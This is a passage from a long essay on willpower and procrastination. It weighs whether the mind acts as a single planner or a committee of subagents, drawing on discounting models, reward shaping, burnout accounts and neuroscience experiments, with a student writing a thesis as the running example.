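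Zeb Kurth-Nelson and David Redish used this idea in 2009 to build a learner from many small learners, each with its own discount factor and value estimates. A learner with a constant γ can compute its prediction error from its present reward, its present estimate and the value of the next situation. A hyperbolic learner needs more information, because the same next value can imply different present values. Suppose the next situation is worth 33.3. The present situation is worth 25 if that value reflects a reward of 100 two days further on, but 16.7 if it reflects a reward of 33.3 received on arrival there. The committee avoids this problem because each member can use the ordinary prediction error, and the hyperbola appears only when the arbitrator combines their values.

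This is a good reason for a brain to keep several values with different discount factors, and neurons with different time scales would be a natural place to look for them. But the members in this design all pursue the same rewards, so they could equally be signals used to evaluate a single planner's proposals. A good fit to behaviour is not strong evidence for the committee either, because a modeller who can choose the weights can fit many other curves too.

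The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved a more general result in 2015, in *Collective Dynamic Choice*. They considered a group, such as a household, whose members have to share one stream of consumption. Each member discounts at a constant rate. If the rates differ, the group can't combine its members' preferences in a way that has all three of these properties:

- If every member prefers one stream to another, so does the group.
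- No single member always gets their way.
- The group's choice between two dated rewards doesn't reverse merely because both come nearer.

The student's two parts show why combining constant discount rates doesn't produce a constant rate. Together they multiply a reward's value by (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5 for the first day of delay. If the combined rate were constant, two days would multiply the value by 0.25. Instead, the parts multiply it by (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34, because the average of two squares is larger than the square of the average unless the two numbers are equal. The second day therefore reduces the value by a smaller proportion than the first.

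The student could keep to the plan she made two days ahead if her arbitrator kept using the weights implied by that plan, 0.64 for the patient part and 0.04 for the impatient one. The sums would then still be 34.0 and 46.2 when the friend calls, and she would stay in. But the impatient part would have only a sixteenth of the patient part's influence on the very evening it cares about. The arbitrator would also have to remember when she made the plan, which a committee that decides afresh each evening by the same rule does not do.

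By Jackson and Yariv's theorem, if the mind is a committee whose members differ in patience, we should expect reversals unless one member makes every decision or the weights shift in this way. But we can't infer a committee from a reversal, because a single planner with a hyperbolic evaluation signal also reverses its preferences.

Many theories use just two members, a "hot" value that appetite or emotion arouses and a "cool" one that fades more slowly. Some economists have built dual-self models on this division. Ainslie objects that people also reverse their preferences over sums of money that are months away, when no appetite is involved. His objection is convincing against a division into hot and cool rewards, but it doesn't apply to a committee whose members all value money and differ only in patience.

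### Delay or risk?

*Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?* (2021), a commentary on Ainslie's article, argues that he gives discounting too much weight. Animals rarely face choices that differ only in timing, and people learn to turn uncertainty into risks they can quantify. A delayed reward is usually also less certain, because the person giving it may fall ill or forget.

This is a serious alternative because it produces the same hyperbola without a committee. Suppose the student is perfectly patient but doesn't know how likely the rewards are to survive each day. If she considers every daily chance of survival from 0 to 1 equally likely, a reward D days away has an expected chance of 1/(1 + D) of surviving until then.

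But if she learns from experience, her preference won't reverse. By the time her friend calls, both rewards have survived for two days, so the daily chance of survival is probably not very low. She now gives the praise a two-thirds chance of surviving another day and a half. That makes the praise worth 66.7 and the party 50, so she stays in as planned. Such a risk can explain why somebody answers differently about three years and nine years at one sitting, but not why she goes out after planning to stay in, unless she fails to update her estimate. Ainslie replies that animals discount hyperbolically over delays of seconds in repeated trials, and that people do so for hypothetical rewards they are told to regard as certain.

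### Are successive selves agents?

The philosopher Michael Bratman objected that a person isn't in a prisoner's dilemma with her future selves, because Sunday's student can't punish Tuesday's the way players in a repeated dilemma can punish one another. Ainslie agrees that she can't retaliate but says the effect is the same as if she could. Sunday's student sees Tuesday's lapse as evidence that later selves won't cooperate, so she has less reason to cooperate herself.

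He illustrates this with a game in which a roomful of people take turns choosing between a dollar for themselves and ten cents for everybody in the room. Each player can see what earlier players chose but cannot punish them for it. Choosing the ten cents is worthwhile only for a player who expects later players to do the same. The game shows that precedent can sustain cooperation without punishment. But unlike the players, who have separate earnings, the student on Tuesday and Sunday is one person with one set of rewards.

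Tuesday's student and Sunday's student have the same objectives, and whatever either learns is available to the other. They differ only in how far away the rewards are, so they aren't subagents. A single planner with a hyperbolic discount curve can account for everything Ainslie says about bargaining, provided she can predict her own choices. The interests Ainslie describes are better candidates for subagents, because the processes that obtain the party and those that obtain the praise can be present at the same time.

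Scott-Kakures points out that hyperbolic discounting explains inconsistency over time, whereas many philosophers want to explain akrasia, in which somebody reaches for the bottle while judging that it would be better not to. On the simplest reading of Ainslie, the drinker at noon just prefers the whiskey. According to Scott-Kakures, Ainslie answers that her belief in a better option is a kind of weak personal rule, which has failed to stop her. A committee whose members have different discount factors explains akrasia more directly. When the friend calls, the student's patient part still prefers to stay in, by 71.6 to 50, even though the committee's total now favors going out. A single-planner model could give the same explanation, with a patient evaluation signal in place of the patient part.

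### Is it rational to treat one evening as a precedent?

Bratman also worries, in an objection Scott-Kakures develops, that a past choice is evidence about the next one but doesn't seem to be a reason for it. If the student stays in tonight because she stayed in last time, she is predicting her behaviour when she ought to be deciding what to do. And if tonight's choice only reveals what sort of person she is, going out can't make her any worse than she already was.

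I think part of this objection succeeds. If the student stayed in solely to get good news about herself, she would be making a mistake, like putting a thermometer in the fridge to bring down a fever. But tonight's choice can also change what happens later. In five days she will remember it, and her confidence in her plan will affect whether following it seems worthwhile. If a lapse tonight would make her give up, it is rational to avoid it.

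How much one party harms a student's plan depends partly on how much harm she expects it to do. If she thinks one party ruins everything, she has a strong reason to stay in, but she may abandon the whole plan if she goes out anyway. She has no reason to stay in on any night if she thinks one party means nothing. Either belief can be self-fulfilling. Intertemporal bargaining can therefore explain why a person keeps a rule she already trusts, but it is less clear how she could rationally come to trust a new one. Ainslie finds a partial answer in the advice of Alcoholics Anonymous to stay sober one day at a time, which restarts the bargaining from a low level of trust.

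### Resolve and suppression

Ainslie used to equate willpower with resolve. In his 2021 article he adds *suppression*, which means keeping attention away from a temptation or holding down its apparent value. He compares resolve to a legislative minority saving an unpopular measure by attaching it to a larger, more popular bill, and suppression to the minority using its time on the floor to avoid recognising its opponents. The student uses resolve if she sees tonight as a test of her plan, and suppression if she refuses to picture the party.

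To suppress the temptation, a single planner would keep the thought of the party from coming up for evaluation, while a committee would have to keep the impatient part's bid from reaching the arbitrator. Under either model, suppression only postpones the comparison. Pigeons can manage it for a few seconds, and Ainslie describes birds that turned around or pecked the wall beside the key while they waited for their grain. But a thesis takes a month, and the student will compare her options again many times before it is done.

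Some psychologists have proposed that suppression draws on a reserve of willpower that runs down with use. Ainslie doubts this. People who expect a demanding task show the same drop in self-control as people who have just finished one. Later attempts to repeat the original experiments found a small effect or none, though researchers still dispute the methods. Ainslie thinks suppression feels effortful because it keeps a person from more rewarding thoughts. On this view, suppression is a separate mechanism without a separate source of motivation. The student will keep it up only while it seems worth the trouble, and over a long period that depends on resolve.

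Massin and Gauchot (2021), in *Resolve is always effortful*, accept the distinction but deny that resolve can be effortless. They argue that the apparent examples are habits left by earlier acts of resolve. Ainslie's examples include Orthodox Jewish smokers who feel no urge to smoke on the Sabbath, and flight attendants who feel none during flights. He replies that applying a rule often takes trivial mental effort, and that whether to still call a settled rule "resolve" is a question of usage.

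Ainslie also describes a difference in behaviour, so the dispute isn't only about words. A few days' lapse weakens a habit that rests on resolve, unless the person had a good excuse, but it doesn't weaken an ordinary habit such as dressing in a certain order. The student should find it easy to resume her eight o'clock sessions after missing three to look after her sister, but much harder after missing three because she didn't feel like working.

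## What keeps a long-term plan going

Resolve gives the student a reason to work tonight, but it doesn't make the work more pleasant. If every session brings only discomfort until she earns the degree, she has to talk herself into working thirty times. Many people who finish long projects seem to find it easier, partly because being on course already feels good to them.

### Pride at the desk

Byrnes thinks this feeling comes from what he calls Approval Reward. In *Social drives 1*, he traces much of human social life to one innate circuit that produces four kinds of reward, including this one. He explains it in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* with an imaginary friend, Zoe. Her good mood is rewarding to him, so he wants her to like what he does. He then comes to feel the reward even when Zoe is absent and he only imagines what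 she would think. Byrnes believes this is why people take pride in following social norms even when nobody is watching.

Pride helps the student work on her thesis because she feels it while she is still at her desk. Even a learner that can credit only what it did in the last second or two can therefore connect pride with working. If a session causes her 1 unit of discomfort and the thought of her supervisor's respect brings 1.5 units of pleasure, the session has a net value of 0.5 to her, without counting the degree.

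Byrnes thinks people act for one of two reasons. Either the act has regularly come within about a second of some innate reward, or they have its purpose in mind as they act, like somebody going upstairs to fetch a sweater. The student can't think about her degree for a whole hour while trying to make a table add up. On Byrnes's account, something more immediate has to keep her working, and pride is a good candidate.

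But pride supports whatever the people she admires like. In the discussion under *Social drives 2*, Byrnes gives the example of Carol, who admires Doris and so feels good about being honest if Doris likes honesty, and about wearing baggy jeans if Doris likes those. If the student most admires a friend who finds theses ridiculous, she will go to the party out of pride. A reader pointed out that approval might keep people punishing those who break a norm, but that something else must have started it. Byrnes agreed that other motives come first. He also calls parts of the theory speculative because, as far as he knows, no one has yet found the groups of neurons that would sort other people into friends and enemies.

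This reward fits the committee model as easily as the single-planner model. In a committee, it would go to the esteem subagent during the session instead of a month later, while in a single planner it would raise the value the planner assigns to the thought of working.

One sceptical forum writer thinks people hardly ever work out distant plans for themselves. Byrnes had used the example of someone showing foresight by ordering a cake a week before eating it. The sceptic replied that the person had probably just picked up the habit of ordering food in advance, because eating the cake a week later is too late for the reward to reinforce ordering it. Similarly, the sceptic argued, pupils about to leave school look at universities because that is what people like them do. Their behaviour looks like planning because, over many generations, people copied those who had done well.

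If this is right, the student doesn't need to write thirty theses to learn that the first session is worthwhile. Other people have written them, and she has inherited what they learned as a story about what a good student does. That seems a plausible explanation of why she enrolled. It explains less well how she rearranges the whole project when her supervisor moves abroad, though there may be stories to copy for that too. The sceptic relies mostly on introspection and admits to knowing little about the relevant sciences. Either a committee or a single planner could also follow a copied plan, since the student still has to prefer working on it tonight to lying on the sofa.

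### Points that follow the value of the plan

Pride rewards a session by roughly how it would look to somebody. A more exact method is to add a reward equal to the gain in long-run value:

F = γV(next) − V(now)

Here F is the added reward, V(now) is the value of the student's position before she acts, and V(next) is its value afterwards. The formula for F is the prediction error without its reward term.

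With γ = 0.99, the whole thesis is worth 18.35 to her tonight. After one session, 29 remain and the plan is worth 19.55. Working therefore earns an added reward of 0.99 × 19.55 − 18.35 = 1.00, which cancels the discomfort. If she rests, the plan is still worth 18.35 tomorrow, so the added reward is 0.99 × 18.35 − 18.35 = −0.18.

| | Reward tonight | Added reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | −1 | 1.00 | 0 |
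| Rest | 0 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| Rest, with no evening to spare | 0 | −18.35 | −18.35 |

A student who considered only tonight would now work, because the added rewards make tonight's payoff reflect the later effects of her choice. The last row assumes a deadline so close that missing one evening loses her the degree. Without a deadline, one wasted evening does her so little harm that even a perfect points system gives her only a slight incentive to work.

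The added rewards also don't change which plan is best in the long run. Over two steps they come to

γV₁ − V₀ + γ(γV₂ − V₁) = γ²V₂ − V₀

so the value in the middle cancels, and the same happens over any number of steps. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that rewards of this form are safe in this sense, even if V is only a guess. Careless rewards aren't. If the student gets two points for every page she adds and loses none for deleting one, she can write and delete the same page all month. Under the formula, deleting the page costs her what writing it earned.

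In *Cognitive prostheses for goal achievement* (2019), Falk Lieder and colleagues used a computer to work out the long-run value of each option and show people the gain as points. In four experiments, ranging from artificial planning problems to a to-do list with points, the method helped people make better decisions faster, procrastinate less and finish more of their work on time.

The experiments don't show why people did badly without the points. Points would help both someone who discounts steeply and someone who stops looking ahead too early, since neither would need to think beyond the next step. They would also help a committee whose arbitrator adds up its bids, if some part cares about points.

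V is hard to find. In the actor-critic design, which Demski discusses in *The Credit Assignment Problem*, a critic estimates value and an actor learns from those estimates. Lieder's computer was an outside critic that already had the right answers. The student has only her own critic, which has had no finished thesis to learn from. If it wrongly estimates that colour-coding her notes brings the degree closer, she will earn points for colour-coding. A learner with unlimited time would eventually discover the error, but a student who looks only at tonight's points would not.

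### Deadlines people set themselves

The student can also change the choice she will face later. When her friend calls, she prefers going out by 10 units, so a promise to accept an immediate penalty worth more than that if she goes out would keep her at home. Two days ahead, she still prefers staying in and doesn't expect to incur the penalty, so she has good reason to make the promise.

Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch tested whether people would set themselves binding deadlines in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002). They studied 99 professionals in two sections of a course that required three papers. In one section, the instructor set evenly spaced deadlines. In the other, people chose their own deadlines and lost 1 per cent of a paper's grade for each day it was late. Someone who trusted herself completely would have chosen the last day of the course for all three papers,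 since she could still hand them in early. Most people chose an earlier date for at least one paper.

Their choices weren't ideal. The average grade was about 86 in the section that chose its own deadlines and 89 in the section with evenly spaced ones. The sections may have differed in other ways, but a second study had similar results. Sixty students proofread three long texts over three weeks, earning 10 cents for every error they found and losing a dollar for every day they were late. Those with evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors, those who had set their own came next, and those with a single deadline at the end found the fewest.

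Later work gives stronger evidence that people want deadlines than that deadlines help them. Alberto Bisin and Kyle Hyndman (2020), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, again found that many students wanted to set their own deadlines, but doing so didn't appear to increase the share of tasks they completed. A student who misjudges how tempted she will be can easily choose a deadline that is too late or a penalty that is too small.

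A self-imposed deadline, like other forms of self-binding, favours neither model. A single planner would set one if she foresaw that she would change her mind, and so would a committee if its impatient part didn't care yet.

### A standing decision or a series of next steps

A forfeit works by making the tempting option worse. But people often decide to do something on Monday and then do it, even though the decision didn't change their options. Philosophers disagree about what such a decision adds.

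*Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* describes two views of long projects. The first, which it attributes to Sripada (2025), is that a long project is only a series of decisions about the next step. On this view, someone who spends half a day assembling furniture keeps choosing the next screw, and her behaviour looks steady because the rewards and options stay the same. On Bratman's view, she can also decide now about something far off, and the resulting intention is "sticky", meaning that she doesn't reconsider it at every opportunity to drop it.

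The paper tests these views on a person who has to do something unpleasant before Friday and can put it off each day, while the risk of missing the deadline grows. Suppose the student has to ring the finance office. The call causes her 4 units of discomfort. She counts anything later than today at three quarters of its size, so a call tomorrow counts as 3. Missing the deadline costs her 60, which she counts as 45. The chance that something will prevent tomorrow's call is 1 per cent if she waits on Monday, 2 per cent if she waits on Tuesday and 4 per cent if she waits on Wednesday. These are her expected costs, if she assumes each time that she really would call the next day:

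| | Call today | Call tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 4 | 3.42 |
| Tuesday | 4 | 3.84 |
| Wednesday | 4 | 4.68 |

If she decides afresh every day, she calls on Wednesday. On Sunday, a call on Monday counts as 3 and a call on Tuesday as 3.42, so she plans to call on Monday. With a sticky intention, she calls on Monday without recalculating. According to the paper, psychological studies have found that people can plan such a task for early in the week and carry it out.

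The paper considers and rejects three ways a theory based on reinforcement learning might explain the Monday call. One is that people's actions reveal their true preferences, so a student who calls on Monday can't have found the call a burden. But then nobody could ever resist a temptation, because whatever people did would be what they found most attractive. Another is that she calculates the growing risk and adopts a general policy of acting early. In the example, the risk alone would make her call only on Wednesday, so the policy would have to make her call two days sooner, and something would have to stop her from abandoning it on Monday.

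The remaining explanation is that she imagines the early call so thoroughly that its steps join into a single unit. This would help if she kept losing track partway through the steps. It doesn't obviously help with postponing, since she can still compare "call today" with "call tomorrow" no matter how few steps each contains.

The paper concludes that memory must preserve a commitment to a future act, as well as supply the facts and past episodes on which reinforcement learning models rely. A defender of Sripada's view could answer that breaking a decision does harm in itself, such as the loss of self-trust that Ainslie emphasizes. If going back on Sunday's decision does the student more than 0.58 units of harm, she will call on Monday even if she redoes the sum.

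The two views then make the same prediction for Monday but different predictions if the call becomes harder. Suppose she hears on Monday morning that the finance office staff are in a bad mood, which raises the discomfort from 4 units to 6. Postponing now spares her about 1.1 units. If the penalty for breaking a decision is 0.8 units, she will put the call off if she recalculates, but may not consider doing so if her intention is sticky. Researchers could look for this difference by slightly changing the discomfort of a task after people have decided to do it.

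Neither the committee nor the single planner, as described so far, includes such a memory. Bids and verdicts both concern what to do or think now. If Bratman is right, both models need something that prevents a settled question from being reopened. Either model could include this, for example as an arbitrator that keeps using the weights from the evening of the decision.

### A planner that has spent its credit

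Intentions can wear out. Someone who has pushed herself through months of work may find that she can't make herself open the file, although she still thinks she should. In *Ayn Rand’s model of “living money”; and an upside of burnout* (2024), Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, describes this as a kind of bankruptcy, using what she calls a toy model.

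In Salamon's model, the conscious planner, which thinks in words, has to earn willpower from the rest of the mind. Without the planner's direction, the older and more bodily processes still lead a person to do many sensible things, such as eating when hungry and going for a walk when restless. The planner can see further ahead, and it spends credit to get them to do things that don't make sense to them yet. For example, it might make someone go on a string of disappointing first dates. If she then finds a good long-term relationship, the planner gets back more credit than it spent. If its plans keep failing to bring anything the rest of the mind can feel as good, the credit runs out and she burns out.

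The comparison with money comes from Ayn Rand's novels. In Rand's ideal economy, people can earn money only by making something that others want, but anyone with savings can pay others to do work that seems pointless to those doing it. An entrepreneur bets her savings on a factory that may earn them back. An heir to a bank lends out of pity, without caring whether borrowers can repay, and ruins the bank. A planner can waste willpower in the same way, on goals it calls good without checking whether they benefit the person. It can also use willpower on goals it honestly expects to help, and have all of them fail.

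Suppose the student's planner starts with 20 units of credit, spends 1 on each session and gets nothing back until the degree. It runs out after session 20, so a thesis worth 60 units fails with ten sessions to go. If her supervisor's praise for a finished chapter returns 5 units after session 10 and again after session 20, those 10 units are exactly enough for the planner to reach the end.

A reader asked how this could work for retirement savings, which pay out once in a lifetime, or for donations to distant causes, which may never benefit the donor. The reader suggested that quicker successes elsewhere may sustain such projects, that the mind may give credit for benefits it predicts, or that people may enjoy watching the balance grow and feeling like a decent person. The last suggestion is close to Byrnes's account of pride.

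Plans that prevent something bad have trouble getting credit, because when they succeed, nothing seems to happen. Another reader had made himself do homework for years to avoid some later disaster. The homework was always less fun than video games, and the disaster never came, so his planner got no credit and his brain learned to ignore the warnings instead of learning that they had worked.

Demski raised a related question about what the planner gets credit for. Trust in the planner is in effect model-free if it depends only on the planner's record of success and failure. It is model-based if the rest of the mind can recognise a good attempt that failed through bad luck, or a foolish one that happened to succeed. Someone objected to these labels, and Demski accepted the objection, because an ordinary model-free learner that has learned to value three in a row in Connect Four will credit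 the moves that got it there even if it loses the game. The distinction still matters for the student, whose planner needs some credit for a sound chapter even if her supervisor dislikes it.

Giving credit for effort can keep a person using a method that works poorly. One participant imagined struggling every night to put down his phone and congratulating himself when he managed it by half past eleven. If he had judged himself only by how much he slept, he would have got fed up and installed an app to block the screen.

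Salamon sees an advantage in burnout. A burnt-out person can do little except what already appeals to her, so she can find out what that is and which small efforts quickly prove worthwhile. A reader objected that studying oneself also takes willpower. He suggested separate accounts of willpower, so that somebody could burn out at work and still play tennis. Salamon agreed that her model was too simple. She added that healthy people seem to wake up each morning with some of their willpower restored, which doesn't fit the model either.

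*My Model Of EA Burnout* instead attributes burnout among effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can, to serving the values they think they should have while neglecting the ones they actually have, such as comfort, beauty and novelty. A practitioner who discussed Salamon's essay with her compares burnout to a strike by parts of a person that have been ignored for too long. He expects it even when the planner is right. For example, someone with an outdated fear of other people might push themselves through parties, benefit from going, and still burn out because they kept overriding the fear. In Salamon's model, the benefits should have restored their credit.

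All of this rests on anecdotes, but the accounts predict different rates of burnout among people whose projects go well. If burnout comes from plans that don't produce results, these people should rarely burn out. If it comes from overriding other motives, they should burn out about as often as everyone else who pushes themselves as hard.

Salamon's model is closest to the mixed view, in which there is one planner among simpler motives. Her model and Alexander's version would both gain some support if failure at work also weakened unrelated plans, such as cleaning the house, though tiredness and depression could have the same effect.

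### Negotiating with parts

If other motives can stop supporting a plan, the obvious response is to ask them what they want, which is roughly what Internal Family Systems therapy does. Suppose the student asks the part of her that likes watching series, and the answer that comes to mind is one evening a week without guilt. She keeps Fridays free and works more steadily on the other days.

Trials of the therapy have been small, and they have measured illness and distress rather than whether people finish projects. Nancy Shadick and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 79 people with rheumatoid arthritis to nine months of a programme based on the therapy or to education about their illness. At the end, the therapy group did better on overall pain and physical function. A year later its members still reported less joint pain, fewer depressive symptoms and more self-compassion, but there was no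 lasting improvement in anxiety or in the disease itself. Hilary Hodgdon and colleagues treated 17 adults who had post-traumatic stress disorder after childhood trauma. Most of those they assessed a month after treatment no longer met the criteria for the disorder, but the study had no control group.

A more useful trial, by Shelley Haddock and colleagues (2017), compared the therapy with cognitive behavioural and interpersonal therapy, both established treatments for depression, in 37 female university students. Symptoms fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them, though the trial may have been too small to detect one. Even so, the established treatments don't involve negotiating with sub-personalities, so their clients' improvement didn't depend on it.

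Even if the therapy clearly succeeded in a trial, that wouldn't show that parts are agents, because clients also get an attentive therapist, permission to admit unwelcome wishes and an hour a week to think about them. The student's bargain might work because a plan with free Fridays is better than one without them. A single planner who took the drop in her comfort signal into account could have arrived at the same timetable. A more informative trial would give two groups the same exercises and amount of attention, but describe the conflicting wishes to one group as parts and to the other as predictions that may be out of date. If the first group did better, talking to parts would be a good technique, but this still wouldn't show that parts are agents, since people may simply find it easier to be patient with a character than with a prediction.

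## Whether behaviour and brain recordings can tell the two models apart

The student's free Fridays could come from an agreement between her parts or from a single planner with a better timetable. Most of what people do about temptation fits both models. Economists have shown why by building theories with two selves and then proving that one self would make the same choices.

### Two selves that choose like one

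In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1981), Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin divide a person into a planner and a series of doers. Each doer exists for one period and cares only about that period. The planner cares about the whole lifetime but can't spend or consume anything, so it has to manage the doers much as the owner of a firm manages employees. It can change what a doer enjoys, for instance by attaching guilt to spending, or remove some of the doer's options. The theory explains why people once put money into Christmas clubs, savings accounts that paid little interest and kept the money out of reach until December. Someone with a constant discount factor and no trouble controlling herself would choose an ordinary account.

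In this theory, only the planner looks ahead and neither side learns, so the theory is closer to Scott Alexander's planner among instincts than to a committee of subagents.

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's *A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control* (2006) models a person as one long-run self and a new short-run self in every period. The selves agree about how pleasant the present is, but only the long-run self cares about the future. The short-run self acts, but the long-run self can change what it wants. Doing so causes a loss of value that rises with the pleasure the short-run self has to give up. Fudenberg and Levine prove that the outcome is the same as if one self maximised total value minus this loss from self-control.

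Suppose the student's cost is a tenth of the square of the pleasure she gives up tonight, compared with the most pleasant option available:

| | Pleasure tonight | Value including later benefits | Net value without the series | Net value with the series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk | −1 | 6 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| Café | 1 | 5 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Series | 5 | 3 | not available | 3.0 |

If the internet is down, the café is the most pleasant option. Working at the desk means giving up 2 units of pleasure, which lowers the value of her evening by only 0.4, so she goes to the desk. When the internet works, choosing the desk would mean giving up 6 units, which would lower the value by 3.6, so she goes to the café. Her evening is worth 5.6 when the series is unavailable and 3.4 when it is available, so she would give up as much as 2.2 units beforehand to have the connection cut.

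With the committee that minimised its largest loss, she also went to the café when the series was available and to the desk when it wasn't. A single self with a rising cost of control produces the same pattern, even though it looked like a compromise between two parts.

An experiment by Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin (1999) has the same ambiguity. People who had to keep a seven-digit number in mind chose chocolate cake over fruit salad more often than people who had to remember two digits. Fudenberg and Levine can say that the memory task made self-control harder. In a committee, the same task could weaken the bids of whichever parts depend on working memory.

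How an experimenter describes the options also matters. Berns, Laibson and Loewenstein (2007), in *Intertemporal Choice*, report that children waited longer for two pretzels if they had to think of them as little brown logs than if they thought of them as tasty. Adults discount a delayed sum less steeply when they read the date of payment than when they read the number of days until it. This fits Byrnes's view that people have preferences over thoughts, because the outcome stays the same while the thought of it changes. But it could also fit a model in which subagents bid according to how the options are described.

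Choices can still rule out particular theories. If making the seaside trip a little better stopped people from booking the conference, for instance, that would be evidence against an ordinary planner. But choices alone can't show how many subagents there are, because for any set of bids and any rule for combining them, one can write a single formula that ranks the options in the same way and attribute it to a single planner.

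### What a brain recording would have to find

A brain recording might reveal several rewards, several learners or several planners. The single-planner model already assumes several rewards, since food and esteem each have their own evaluation signal. Several learners would be better evidence for a committee, but only if each one promotes the actions that have led to its own reward, rather than just correcting its own predictions as an evaluator might. Finding several planners, each working out steps towards its own objective, would show that the single-planner model is wrong.

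### Now and later in the scanner

In 2004 Samuel McClure and colleagues scanned 14 people while they chose between a smaller gift voucher sooner and a larger one later. Sometimes the earlier voucher was available that day, and sometimes both were weeks away.

The researchers were testing a simplified form of hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward available today counts in full and any later reward is multiplied by βγᴰ, where D is the delay and β is below 1. If β is 0.7 and γ is close to 1, 20 dollars today is worth more than 24 dollars in two weeks, which is valued at about 16.8. When both payments are two weeks further away, the 24 dollars are worth more, at about 16.8 compared with 14. One can read the formula as the sum of two systems, one that values every reward at 0.7 of its size and another that adds the remaining 0.3 only if the reward is immediate.

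The scans seemed to show two such systems. Areas of the prefrontal cortex were active in all the choices, while the dopamine system and regions connected with it were active only when one voucher was immediate. In those choices, the relative activity of the two systems predicted what the person chose. Berns and colleagues, two of whom had taken part in the study, thought it supported a splicing of two systems but added that the data were purely correlational.

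Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher proposed a simpler explanation in 2007. People usually value an immediate reward more than a delayed one, so a region that tracks the value of any reward will respond more strongly when one of the rewards is immediate. They offered people 20 dollars now or a larger sum six hours to 180 days later, and used each person's choices to work out how steeply that person discounted delayed rewards. Activity in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with the value of the delayed sum to that person. It fell faster with delay in impatient people than in patient ones. If these regions valued only immediate rewards, their activity would have fallen more steeply with delay than the person's choices implied.

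Kable and Glimcher's result is strong evidence against McClure's interpretation, because it comes from several of the regions that interpretation relies on and predicts how activity in them differs from person to person. It is much weaker evidence against committees in general. An arbitrator that adds up bids also produces a total, and a scanner that averages over many thousands of cells could easily record only that total.

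Bernd Figner and colleagues (2010) tested for a causal role by using magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the left lateral prefrontal cortex. People then chose immediate rewards more often, but rated the rewards as just as attractive as before. The disruption seems to have affected how values lead to choices, as one would expect if the region helps people act on values they already have. The experiment doesn't distinguish between two explanations of this role, since the region could support a planner's control over its own attention or act as a committee's arbitrator.

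### Two ways to learn about one reward

The best-known attempt to find two decision systems inside one person is the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. A participant first chooses between two symbols. One leads to a certain pair of new symbols in 70 per cent of cases and to a different pair in the rest. The other does the reverse. The participant then picks a symbol from the new pair and may win some money. Each symbol's chance of winning drifts slowly throughout the experiment.

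Rare transitions are informative because model-free and model-based learners respond to them differently. Suppose the student can take the red bus, which goes to the north library on 70 per cent of evenings and the south library on the rest, or the blue bus, which does the opposite. One evening the red bus takes her south, and she finds an excellent seat. A model-free learner credits the red bus and takes it again. A model-based learner raises her estimate of the south library's value, say from 0.5 to 0.7, and leaves the north library's at 0.5. The red bus is then worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56 and the blue bus 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64, so she switches to the blue bus.

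Daw's 17 participants showed signs of both kinds of learning. A reward made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as model-free learning predicts, but the effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as model-based learning predicts. Many researchers concluded that people combine two systems. But the scans didn't separate the systems neatly, since prediction errors in the ventral striatum reflected both model-free and model-based values.

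Later work has weakened the behavioural evidence as well. Thomas Akam and colleagues showed in 2015 that a learner without any planning can look like a planner in this task if it remembers where rewards have recently been and learns a separate habit for each case. Conversely, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare (2020) found that people who plan but misunderstand the task can look like a mixture of the two systems. When the researchers explained the task more fully, participants relied almost entirely on model-based choice. Wouter Kool and colleagues had pointed out in 2016 that planning in the original version hardly earned more money than not planning, so people had little reason to make the effort.

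Even the original interpretation gives little support to subagent models. The two systems, if they exist, are learners with the same objective, money, and they differ only in how they estimate which bus will bring it. The student's conflict between comfort and esteem could occur entirely within either system.

### One reward divided among many neurons

Recordings from individual neurons contradict the earlier view that the dopamine system broadcasts a single prediction error to much of the brain. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, by Mani Hamidi and Terrence Deacon, cites a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues as evidence that the brain doesn't reduce its objectives to a single number, but the study's finding, though real, doesn't imply that.

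The data came from mice that ran down a virtual corridor with towers on both sides and got a drop of water if they then turned towards the side with more towers. During the run, some dopamine neurons responded to the mouse's position, others to the angle of its view, and others to towers on one side. When the water came, nearly all of them responded similarly.

Lee and colleagues explain this by treating the value estimate as a sum of contributions from many features of the situation. Each neuron receives information about only some of the features, so it signals the prediction error for those features, and these errors add up to the ordinary prediction error. For example, the towers a mouse has seen so far might contribute 4 units of expected reward and its position 3, for a total of 7. A moment later, the towers contribute 6 and the position 2, for a total of 8. With γ = 1 and no reward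 yet, the neuron for towers signals +2 and the neuron for position signals −1, which add up to the total error of 8 − 7 = 1. Both signals concern the same drop of water, even though their opposite signs could look like a conflict between subagents for comfort and esteem.

To test the theory, the researchers reanalysed recordings of 303 neurons in 20 mice. If a neuron that responds to towers on the left only registers what the mouse sees, it should respond equally to every such tower. If it signals an error in expected reward, it should respond more when the tower adds to a lead, because the mouse becomes surer of its choice. The neurons responded much more strongly to towers that confirmed the lead. A later study, *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories*, also found visual responses in dopamine neurons that fit the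 theory, though it notes that these responses might instead come from another visual area of the brain.

The study shows one reward and, on the simplest version of the theory, one learner spread over many cells. In another version, the errors stay separate when they return to the regions that store values, which would produce several learners. The experiment couldn't show whether those learners had different objectives, because it used only one kind of reward.

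### Hunger and thirst on separate lines

Bodily needs are more promising because they really are different interests. Weber, Yee and colleagues (2025) argue in *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning* for a version of reinforcement learning in which rewards begin with signals from inside the body, mostly below awareness, and depend on the body's state and the animal's goals. Their article reviews and interprets other research, so its support for separate pathways depends on the experiments it reviews.

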